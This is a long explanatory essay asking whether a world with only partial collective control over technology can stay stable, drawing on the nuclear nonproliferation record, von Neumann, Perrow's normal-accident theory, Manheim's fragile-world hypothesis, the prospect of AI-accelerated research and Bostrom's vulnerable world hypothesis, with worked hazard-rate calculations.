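# Whether a world with partial collective control over technological change is stable

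## The claim and what "stable" means

Human societies have some control over technology. Governments license some technologies and ban others, inspectors visit factories, and states sign treaties giving up whole classes of weapons. But no government or alliance can reliably stop everyone who has the means to cause a catastrophe. Writers on the long-term future of humanity disagree about whether a world can remain in this state of partial control. Some argue that it cannot, because technology makes errors and attacks more destructive and leaves less time to correct them. On this view, the world must sooner or later gain much stronger control, find protection by other means, or suffer disaster. The mathematician John von Neumann published an early version of this argument in 1955.

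The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, is an example of control over most actors but not all. Five members may keep nuclear weapons while they pursue disarmament, and the rest agree not to acquire any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that no state diverts plutonium or enriched uranium from civil use to bombs. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, counts 191 states that have joined. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* lists India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan as non-members. North Korea joined in 1985 and, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, withdrew in 2003.

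Membership does not guarantee control either. Iran belongs to the treaty, yet in November 2026 inspectors could reach only one Iranian nuclear site, the Bushehr power plant, according to Outlook India's *Iran Reaffirms NPT Commitment As Hardliners Push For Nuclear Bomb*. A few weeks earlier, the head of the IAEA had told the UN Security Council that his agency could not verify Iran's nuclear material. Still, the treaty has had some effect. The IAEA judges that nearly 30 states could develop nuclear weapons, but only nine are known to have them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives treaties and other nonproliferation efforts part of the credit for that low number.

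### Degrees of control

Partial collective control means that societies can steer or block some technological developments and uses, but cannot reliably stop every actor able to cause a catastrophe. It covers everything between a world where nobody can influence which technologies appear or how people use them and one where a government or coalition can stop every dangerous actor every time. The world has been somewhere between these extremes since nuclear weapons appeared, so we learn little about how safe a world is just from knowing that its control is partial.

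In *The Choice Transition*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas (2024) point to limited foresight, weak concern for the distant future and poor coordination as the barriers that keep humanity from the upper end of the range. They regard these barriers as matters of degree. People can foresee some long-run consequences, care about them a little and sometimes manage to act together, but at the global scale the world falls far short on all three. Improving any one of them would move the world up the range, even if nobody founded a world government.

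The degree of control also differs from one technology to the next. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of fissile material, which is hard and expensive to make, so inspectors can monitor its production. The materials used in biology are easier to get. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored firms could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that customers would not own the machines. This would tighten control over one field without changing the rest of the world order. Even if most technologies are tightly controlled, one that is loosely controlled may be enough for a catastrophe.

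Control can also shrink. New START, the last treaty limiting the nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, said afterwards that the two countries had no bilateral arms control agreements left, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported.

### Three senses of "stable"

*Babel, or the ecological stability discussions* (Grimm and Wissel, 1997) collected 163 definitions of 70 stability concepts from ecology and concluded that the word "stable" alone is too ambiguous to be useful. It recommended separate words for separate properties, including persistence, which is lasting through time, and resilience, which is returning to a reference state after a temporary disturbance. However, *Resilience trinity* (Weise, 2020) notes that the most widely used definition of resilience is the ecologist C. S. Holling's,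 in which a resilient system absorbs changes and still persists. That definition combines the two properties, which are better kept separate when asking whether partial control is stable.

Partial control is persistent if it lasts a long time, and resilient if it returns after a shock such as a world war. Neither property concerns what happens to people in the meantime, so we need a third term, which is not among those Grimm and Wissel recommend. Partial control is survivable if the total chance of catastrophe stays well below one for as long as partial control lasts.

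A condition can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose partial control lasts forty more years, and then some combination of vaccines, sensors and better institutions removes the danger for good. Partial control did not persist and will not return, but nobody came to harm. Or suppose two hostile alliances keep the same weapons and treaties for five centuries, with a small chance of all-out war each year. This arrangement persists by any ordinary measure, and the people living under it would probably call it stable, but they may be unlikely to get through all five centuries.

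Resilience can even be harmful if a world faces the same dangers again each time it returns to partial control. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic analysis of technology and catastrophe, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) imagine a shock that sets the world back to its condition in 1924. The risk of catastrophe might be much lower at first, but the survivors would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards again. After enough repetitions, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

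Bostrom uses the related word "stabilized" in a way that can mislead. He calls the world stabilized with respect to some danger when it has left its present condition of limited policing and limited global governance in such a way that the danger does not lead to an actual catastrophe. A stabilized world is therefore one in which partial control has ended, or at least changed a great deal. So someone who says that partial control is unstable may be on the same side as someone who wants to stabilize the world.

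The answer also depends on how large a harm counts and over what period. Bostrom sets the threshold at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss, so their definition excludes the recoverable disasters that Bostrom's includes. Grimm and Wissel list the time scale among the things that any claim about stability must specify. It matters a great deal here, because a condition that is quite safe for fifty years may be close to hopeless over a thousand.

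### The argument in steps

With those senses apart, the case against partial control can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Technology raises the damage that one error or one hostile act can do.
2. Technology speeds up change, so there is less time to notice a danger and correct it.
3. Under partial control, some actors able to cause a catastrophe remain unrestrained.
4. Control does not improve fast enough by itself to make up for this.

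Therefore partial control ends in disaster, in much stronger control, or in some other form of protection.

The conclusion above is similar to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the claim that some level of technology will make devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. It is weaker than Bostrom's claim because it allows more ways to avoid disaster. "Much stronger control" need not mean a single ruler. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think that many people with differing preferences could steer events well enough if they were good at anticipating problems and agreeing to avoid them. "Some other protection" covers inventions that make an attack harmless or affordable to stop.

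Giving up dangerous technology is not a separate way out, for reasons Bostrom (2009) explains in *The Future of Humanity*. Enough people would have to become unwilling to continue developing it, the decision would have to bind every country and underground group, and it would have to hold for tens of thousands of years. A world able to do that would already have much stronger control.

The premises call for different kinds of evidence. Evidence on whether technology raises the damage a single act can do comes largely from physics, biology and past disasters. Nuclear weapons make this premise easy to believe. The net effect is harder to measure, because the same advances that help people engineer a pathogen also help others detect it and develop a vaccine.

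Supporting claims about speed requires measuring how fast inventions appear and spread, and how long institutions take to respond. The historian Vaclav Smil, whom Bostrom cites, holds that humanity has changed faster and more deeply over the last six generations than at any earlier time on record, but also that the most innovative decade was the 1880s. If both claims are right, change is fast but has not been steadily accelerating. The argument can still hold, because it requires only that change happen faster than correction, which could occur at a constant pace of change if the dangers grew or the institutions slowed down.

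Partial control means, almost by definition, that some capable actors remain unrestrained. How many there are and whether any would act remain open questions, and formal models of many actors and the nuclear record both bear on them. Of the nearly 30 states able to build nuclear weapons, only nine have them, so actors that can build a weapon often don't build it, let alone use it. But this evidence comes from a small group of actors, all of them states with a great deal to lose.

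Most of the dispute, I would expect a careful reader to find, sits with the last premise.

Evidence on whether control keeps pace with danger comes from the history of treaties and bans, from forecasts, and from economic models in which richer societies spend more on safety. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas find it conceivable that foresight and coordination never catch up with the world's growing complexity, but their best guess is that some agent or coalition will eventually be able to steer the world.

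### The arithmetic of survival

We can make "fast enough" exact using the annual hazard, which is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year if none has happened before. If the hazard stays at 0.1 per cent, the chance of surviving one year is 99.9 per cent, and the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent. Over 10,000 years it is about one in 22,000.

A second hazard starts ten times higher, at 1 per cent, but falls by 2 per cent of its own value each year, to 0.98 per cent, then 0.96 and so on. The sum of these yearly hazards over all future years is only 0.5, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 61 per cent. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which the hazard also starts at 1 per cent and at first falls almost as quickly, but then falls more slowly, reaching half its starting value after 50 years, a third after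 100 and a quarter after 150.

| Annual hazard | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 0.1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 0 |
| Starts at 1%, falls by 2% a year | 65% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Starts at 1%, falls ever more slowly | 57% | 22% | 7% | 0 |

The steady hazard gives better odds for about the first 500 years, after which the falling hazard does, by a margin that keeps growing.

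Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the general rule. If δ is the hazard at time t, the probability of surviving for ever is

$$S_\infty = e^{-\int_0^\infty \delta_t\,dt}$$

The integral, which they call cumulative risk, is the area under the curve of the hazard over time. Survival is possible only if cumulative risk is finite, and it can be infinite even if the hazard falls every year. In one of their examples, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by an index of exposure, and safeguards make exposure fall with the inverse square of time. If technology grows more slowly than linearly, cumulative risk is finite. If it grows faster than that, cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain, even with the same safeguards. So refuting the premise that control improves too slowly would take more than a record of steadily improving treaties, because the improvement has to outpace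 the growth of the danger by a sufficient margin.

Bostrom mentions some reasons to hope that the hazard will fall: self-sustaining colonies in space, guidance by superintelligent machines if humanity survives their creation, and the possibility that most of the revolutionary technologies will have been tried within a few centuries, so that any fatal one would already have struck. These are conjectures, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede, citing the philosopher David Thorstad, that writers have mostly asserted the idea of a temporary "time of perils" without a strong defence. Stopping technology where it stands doesn't lower the hazard either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress in the 2025 version of their paper that stagnation is not safe if any risky technology already exists, because the existing hazard continues.

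The hazard can also fall because partial control ends with the discovery of lasting protection. If each year carries a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 2 per cent chance of finding such protection, partial control lasts about 48 years on average and ends in catastrophe about 5 per cent of the time. Without the chance of protection, it lasts 1,000 years on average and always ends in catastrophe. The second world stays under partial control for longer but is much less likely to survive, even though its annual chance of catastrophe is the same.

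This example assumes that the step into safety is free of danger, which it may not be. The risk counted so far is state risk, which accumulates with the time spent in a dangerous condition. Transition risk comes from going through a change, largely regardless of how long the change takes. If the step into safety carried a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total risk would rise from about 5 per cent to about 14 per cent, and most of it would come from that step.

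## Arguments from scale, speed and complexity

Von Neumann wrote *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) for Fortune magazine while serving on the US Atomic Energy Commission. He argued that the growing damage and the shrinking time for correction had a single cause, the way technology runs up against geography and political organization. He insisted that the crisis did not come from accidents or human error.

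### Running out of room

The industrial revolution brought cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication, and each of these made the other two more effective. Von Neumann thought that people mostly used these gains to do things on a larger scale rather than faster, because human reaction times, habits and psychology set the pace of most activities. States, firms and armies grew as a result.

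Technological change was fairly safe while societies had room to grow, because they could absorb the tensions it caused by spreading over more territory and joining into larger political units. Von Neumann regarded this expansion as the safety factor that had let the industrial revolution last for a century and a half. Expansion could not continue once single operations affected areas comparable to the whole Earth.

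He saw the effect first in war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive as military units, and only Russia could take a major defeat without collapsing. In the First World War, people said the admiral of the British fleet could lose the empire in an afternoon, but fleets then were fairly safe from technological surprise. With nuclear weapons, a minor invention might decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure.

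Peaceful technologies could have the same reach. Von Neumann expected that people would learn to control the climate, perhaps by melting ice with thin layers of coloured matter, and that measures in the Arctic might then determine the weather in temperate countries. Nobody has attempted this on the scale he imagined. He also mentioned that carbon dioxide from industry might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, which is a better example of his point because nobody intended it.

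Von Neumann's argument explains well why room to expand no longer protects the world as it once did. It less clearly shows that the danger will rise indefinitely, because that room can run out only once. Political integration, the other half of the safety factor, had not reached its limit in 1955 and still hasn't. Von Neumann called the world "underorganized" as well as undersized, which leaves open whether better organization could make up for the lost room.

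### Bans and small decisions

An obvious remedy is to ban the most dangerous technologies. Von Neumann called this a "pseudosolution" and gave three reasons.

- Useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them for long. Efforts to keep military science apart from open science had worked for perhaps five years at a time, and a ban would have to last much longer.
- Because the techniques are so close, and the harmful ones have military uses, cheating pays. Someone would therefore have to enforce the ban worldwide. An authority capable of that would have to be so extensive and so perfect that its existence would show that the world had already solved its international problems.
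- Prohibiting invention goes against the whole spirit of industrial civilization. He thought this the most important reason. People might accept such a ban after the disasters had happened, but even two world wars had not disillusioned them enough.

The remark about enforcement matters most here, because it makes the proposal circular. A world with partial control can't escape that condition through a complete ban, since enforcing the ban would require complete control. The objection has less force against a ban that only delays. Von Neumann granted that a gain of a few years can be important for military secrets, and the same might be true of a dangerous technology if someone developed a vaccine or a detector in those years. Some restrictions also don't require people to separate useful from harmful knowledge. Under Bostrom's proposal for DNA synthesis, biologists would keep the knowledge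 and the product, while a few monitored firms would keep the machines.

Von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war, but he doubted that the wish to do so would last. The revulsion after the First World War had not survived a serious political crisis twenty years later. He concluded that the remaining option was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He expected that new political forms would be necessary, said that nobody could specify them in advance, and asked only for patience, flexibility and intelligence. So he accepted that the situation was unstable and denied that it had any general cure.

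The word "long" is a problem for this conclusion, because even a small yearly chance of a fatal mistake makes disaster nearly certain eventually if that chance never falls. Small correct decisions bring lasting safety only if some of them make later mistakes less likely or less damaging. He was hopeful because the human species had come through similar tests before. But by his own account, those tests took place in a world with room to spare, so they are rather weak evidence that the species will come through this one.

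### Whether technology could level off

Partial control would be easier to maintain if the list of dangerous technologies stopped growing. Bostrom argued in *The Future of Humanity* that a lasting plateau near today's level of technology is unlikely. He began from what he calls the technological completion conjecture: as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding and policy affect when a capability arrives, but even a neglected line of research gets easier as instruments and understanding improve elsewhere, until completing it takes very little effort.

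The conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues. A permanent ban on one technology would be an example of the second, so anyone who shares von Neumann's doubts about bans has a reason to believe the conjecture.

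If the conjecture is true, it applies to protective capabilities as well as destructive ones. People would eventually have both the engineered pathogen and whatever vaccines, filters and sensors are possible. Which comes first could decide whether anyone survives to have both, and Bostrom allows that the order depends on choices and chance. He also says that having a capability does not mean anyone will use it.

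He considers two kinds of plateau. In one, technology stays roughly where it is. This would require a sudden break with long trends. If growth continued at the rate of the half-century before 2007, when he circulated the paper, the world in 2100 would be almost 50 times richer than in 2007. In the other, technology rises well above its present level but stops before fundamentally changing the human condition, for example by extending healthy life to many centuries.

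Technology would stay on a plateau only if something stopped it from advancing, and Bostrom finds no physical law that would. Ordinary difficulty would only delay progress, because even a long series of feasible steps eventually ends. The obstacle would have to be a task that nobody can break into feasible steps, such as building an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and whose parts nobody can test separately. It would also have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, because a breakthrough in any one of them would end the plateau.

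The remaining possibility is that humanity stops developing technology, which would take the global and permanent decision described in the previous section. Bostrom adds that enforcing this decision through worldwide surveillance or some technology for changing people's motives might itself transform human life. He concedes that a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance could hold technology still for a long time. But a world under such a system would no longer have only partial control over technological change.

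Most of this reasoning concerns very long periods. It gives good reason to think that technology will not stay the same for 10,000 years, but much weaker support for any claim about the next fifty. It also does not establish whether any future capability would let a small group devastate civilization.

### Accidents without enemies

The idea of a system too complex to make safe comes from the study of industrial accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, four things went wrong. Three were failures that had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures, but the combination produced misleading readings. The operators followed their training, which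 made matters worse, and over half the core melted.

Perrow argued that a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will eventually have an accident that nobody could foresee, however hard its managers try. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and nobody can quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can usually stand in for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can at least understand how it fails. Perrow called accidents in systems with both properties "normal" because they result from the system's design, though they may be very rare.

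Catastrophes are rarer still. A chemical plant leak at Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government afterwards counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad, but none was, because a disaster on that scale also requires the wrong wind, a crowd of people nearby and no warning. *Accidents, Normal* attributes both Bhopal and Chernobyl to large, avoidable mistakes. The worst accidents on record are therefore weak evidence that unforeseeable accidents must end in catastrophe.

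*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) extends Perrow's theory from single plants to the whole world. If AI turned the world into one tightly coupled complex system, the theory would imply that we should expect catastrophic failures by default.

Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), reaches a similar conclusion without relying on any one technology. He proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, the systems people depend on will become so fragile that a shock large enough to bring about complete collapse becomes almost certain. Every invention along the way might be harmless by itself. His simplest model is a system that needs all of its N components, where component i fails independently with probability F_i. The chance that the system fails is

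$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-F_i)$$

With ten components that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, the system fails about 10 per cent of the time. With a hundred, it fails about 63 per cent of the time.

Real systems have substitutes and backups, so they are less fragile than the model implies. Manheim's examples suggest that some of these backups are illusory. Car makers had tried to protect their supply chains, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. Researchers studying consumer goods, health care and manufacturing found that 12 to 13 per cent of firms' direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further up the supply chain.

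Three further conditions must hold before a chain of failures causes collapse. People must be unable to go back to simpler technology because the old equipment and skills are gone. Failures must be rare enough for systems to become far too complex for anyone to repair. And the failures must spread from one system to another or share a cause. Manheim thinks each condition is plausible, though he says the risk is probably not yet critical.

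He names three assumptions that would refute the hypothesis if they were false. New technology must continue to favour efficiency over robustness in at least one critical system, such as farming or communications. Economic growth must not make resources so abundant that robustness becomes cheap. And fragility must remain hard to detect. Crutchfield (2020), in *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems*, supports the last assumption by arguing that the process that creates fragility also hides it. But he also believes that the science of complex systems can detect it, and if he is right, the assumption may not hold for long.

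### Whether safety layers must add risk

Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that a society's attempts to guard against accidents may make them worse, because extra warnings and safeguards add complexity and so may help to create new kinds of accident. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Bostrom gives an example from security, where hiring more guards raises the chance that an attacker can recruit at least one of them.

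Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept such cases but reject the general conclusion. They argue that Perrow wrongly treated redundancy, the duplication of parts or checks, as the only way for engineers to improve safety. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or shape plugs so that nobody can wire them wrongly. These measures often simplify a system. Others, such as lifeboats, limit harm even when nobody foresaw its cause. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes.

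Redundancy does not have to add risk either. If each component in the hundred-component system has a backup that also fails 1 per cent of the time, and the backups fail independently, the chance of system failure drops from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. If one component failure in ten also disables the backup, the chance drops only to about 10 per cent. A backup makes things worse only when it causes more failures than it prevents, as happened in Michigan, and whether it does so depends on the design.

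Dulac and colleagues say that simpler, looser systems can usually achieve the same basic goals, with some loss of performance and efficiency. Manheim explains why firms will tend to sacrifice too little of either. A firm can lose no more than its own existence, but its collapse may damage many others, so it spends less on resilience than would be best for everyone. Moderate spending may even make the worst case worse, because it prevents the small failures that would have exposed a weakness before people built larger systems on top of it.

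Manheim mentions computer networks as an apparent counterexample, since they tolerate faults well, but replies that their designers planned for this and only for the faults they expected. Still, air traffic control and computer networks both show that people can build resilience deliberately when some body can set common rules. Nobody can set such rules for the world's supply chains as a whole. The complexity argument therefore depends on the same weakness in coordination as the argument about weapons, though it needs no hostile actors. It calls for a different remedy, because catching would-be attackers would not reduce the risk from a shared pigment factory. Manheim recommends investing in technologies that promote resilience.

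### A century in a decade

Von Neumann assumed that people would continue to set the pace of most activities. Machines that do research would let invention move faster than people can, while government would still move at human speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that such machines could compress a century of technological progress into a decade.

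They argue from growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. In 2025 they estimated that the research effort available from AI systems was growing at least 25-fold a year, with models becoming 10 times more efficient and computing power growing 2.5-fold. This growth barely affects total research effort while AI contributes little of it. Once AI matches the whole human research effort, which they think likely within two decades, the total begins to grow at roughly the AI rate.

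Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for both effects and calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to rise about 600-fold over that decade. In their conservative scenario, effort rises ten-million-fold, even though the scenario assumes that the largest training runs have stopped growing and that AI does not speed up its own improvement.

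The main objection is that thinking is only part of research. Drug trials take time, and laboratories need equipment and staff. MacAskill and Moorhouse respond by raising the required increase to 10,000-fold, which their conservative scenario still exceeds. They add that average progress can be very fast even if particle physics and medicine lag behind mathematics and computer science. This last reply is weaker when applied to survival, which depends more on how quickly the hazardous fields would move than on average progress. A century's worth of mathematics is not dangerous by itself. They suggest that simulation could replace many experiments in synthetic biology, but that is a conjecture about a field where laboratory work has been essential.

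To illustrate such a pace, they imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster. About 200 days would pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic test. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

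MacAskill and Moorhouse expect uneven acceleration. If everything sped up equally, history would only run faster. But people would not think, learn or negotiate ten times faster, terms of office would still last for years, and institutions that learn by trial and error would not have time to make mistakes and correct them. They compare this to living through a century at its normal pace while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

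MacAskill and Moorhouse take seriously the reply that the same research could speed up decisions and defence. AI systems might forecast the effects of policies, check claims, find agreements that human negotiators miss and help verify treaties. Faster research could improve protective equipment, indoor ultraviolet light that kills germs, and systems that detect new pathogens. They expect rapid progress to raise the annual risk of catastrophe for many years, but they do not claim that it would be worse overall than progress at the usual rate.

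Faster technological progress could raise or lower the total risk of catastrophe, because it may increase the annual risk but shortens the period of exposure. Suppose that a century of progress carries a standing risk of 0.1 per cent a year and includes ten dangerous inventions, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe when it arrives. The total risk is about 18 per cent. Compressing the same progress into a decade almost removes the standing risk, but if haste doubles the danger of each invention, the total is about 19 per cent. In this example, speed lowers the total risk only if haste increases the danger of each invention by somewhat less than that, so the outcome depends largely on how well people can decide in a hurry.

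Help from AI may also come too late or go unused. A new weapon might appear before the systems that could defend against it. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and AI might not shorten this much. In early 2025, American and British civil servants working in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful publicly available AI models. Officials might also ignore good advice from AI because they distrust or dislike it. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to adopt and test AI tools before the acceleration begins.

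They also consider slowing the acceleration. Governments could require safety tests before companies release a system, but without international agreement this might only help the countries that refused to take part, much as von Neumann feared that a ban would reward cheating. A leading country could instead build a large enough lead to proceed cautiously, and persuade its rivals to accept this by promising to share the benefits. A third proposal is to begin the acceleration earlier, so that it lasts longer and peaks at a lower rate, though this would leave less time to prepare before it starts.

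## The vulnerable world hypothesis

The arguments from scale, speed and complexity depend on trends, which could slow or reverse. Bostrom's 2019 argument depends on only one sufficiently bad invention. The worry behind it dates back to the atomic bomb. In 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society could continue to exist or must destroy itself, and the LessWrong entry *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* lists his speech as an early version of the idea. Bostrom defined its terms and sorted the dangers into types.

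### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, since a technology cannot be uninvented. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, either invariably or by default. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

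In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom, in his main thought experiment, asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, rather than fissile material.

Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade his colleagues not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret further. If he had convinced the US government to ban physics research, the dismissed physicists would have wondered what was so dangerous, some would have worked it out, and scientists in other countries would have discovered it independently. After the first few cities burned, the public might have supported confiscating all glass and batteries, but pieces of glass would have remained everywhere.

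In the milder of the two outcomes Bostrom describes, people abandon the cities and live under strict surveillance without glass or electricity. In the worse one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble a bomb. Recovery would bring the danger back, because the survivors would remember or rediscover the method.

Nobody chose to make nuclear weapons difficult to build. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000. The energy is cheap, but the fissile material is difficult to produce, and that difficulty has protected the world.

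### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is a conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point attain a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
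- Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states see their vital security interests at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

This is close to partial collective control, though it covers people's motives as well as the means of restraining them. It also applies inside well-run countries, since no state manages to prevent every murder.

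Bostrom set a high threshold for devastation. His figure of 15 per cent of the world's population killed is more than twice the share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. He still set it below extinction, because he wanted a harm just bad enough that people who distrust surveillance or world government might accept such measures to prevent it.

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, since the world might leave the default condition in time. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and says this reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He leaves open whether the dangers of such powers outweigh this reason.

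### Four types of vulnerability

In Bostrom's type 0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk of catastrophic accident. For example, physicists have considered whether a high-energy experiment might create strange matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself until it has consumed the planet. Their analyses put the chance of this as negligible, but they could be mistaken. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute.

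Bostrom reserves the label "type 0 vulnerability" for cases in which the people in charge would have gone ahead with a technology even if they had coordinated well, because they expected the benefits to exceed the costs. Strictly speaking, then, these cases don't result from a gap in control. Stronger control would help only if it improved risk assessment or held back less careful people after someone had noticed the danger.

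Type 1 is mass destruction by individuals or small groups who exploit the gap in policing, as with the easy bomb. A weapon can create this vulnerability if it is either extremely easy to use or extremely destructive. If a team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, a single success would be enough, and Bostrom expects civilization would probably fall within a few years. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is willing to commit mass destruction and impossible to deter. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people.

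Under type 2a, a few powerful actors have an incentive to cause destruction. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces, including missiles on submarines, that the other could not expect to destroy in a first strike. Bostrom imagines instead that submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would then have survived fairly well, or at least believed it would, and leaders who wanted peace might have attacked out of fear. The gap is in global governance, because nobody could have compelled both sides to disarm. Better domestic policing would not have closed it. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the control modern states have over their own citizens.

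Type 2b consists of small harms by many people that add up to devastation. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, warming by 2100 might be 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. No single driver or factory could cause this, but each would gain by continuing to burn fuel. This type too depends mainly on the gap in global governance, since each state would be tempted to leave cutting emissions to others. Policing would not need to be perfect, because emissions accumulate slowly and a few cheats would make little difference.

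Preventing some dangers would require closing both gaps. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single state that declined to police its citizens would endanger everyone else.

### Why partial measures fall short

Bostrom considers several less drastic remedies and argues that each fails against at least some vulnerabilities. Stopping all invention would require control that the world lacks, and in his view it would do so much harm that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. Giving up particular lines of research makes more sense. Enriching uranium with lasers, for example, might make bomb material easier to produce while lowering the price of nuclear power only slightly. He also recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. This can change the order in which inventions arrive, but it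 offers no lasting solution if protection remains much harder than destruction.

Secrecy delays rediscovery but doesn't prevent it. Restricting materials works for plutonium but would not work for glass and batteries. Deterrence fails against people who don't care what happens to them, even if the police catch all of them afterwards.

The value of changing people's motives depends on the type of vulnerability. Where only a few states have the dangerous capability, a small change could matter a great deal. A safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. Bostrom is less hopeful where millions of people each do a little harm. He imagines an action that saves each person a fraction of their income but devastates civilization if half the world does it, and he guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half the world. If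 people became altruistic enough to resist savings of up to 2 per cent, they would avert disaster only where the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent.

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might bring only a 5 or 10 per cent reduction in the risk of destruction by small groups, because nobody knows how destructive a future weapon would be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks the toll is roughly equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Killing 15 per cent of humanity might therefore take more than a thousand attackers or only one.

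Suppose that 1,000 people are willing to use the weapon, and that the number needed for devastation is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Reducing the group to 500 averts disaster only if the number needed lies between 500 and 1,000. For a group of N people, with the number needed spread in this way from 1 to N, the reduction in risk is

$$\frac{\log 2}{\log N}$$

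Halving a group of 1,000 people reduces the risk by 10 per cent, and halving a group of a million reduces it by 5 per cent. These figures depend heavily on Bostrom's assumption that each tenfold range is equally likely. If every whole number from 1 to 1,000 were equally likely instead, halving the group of 1,000 would halve the risk. Bostrom's assumption seems better for weapons that do not yet exist, because even the order of magnitude is unknown.

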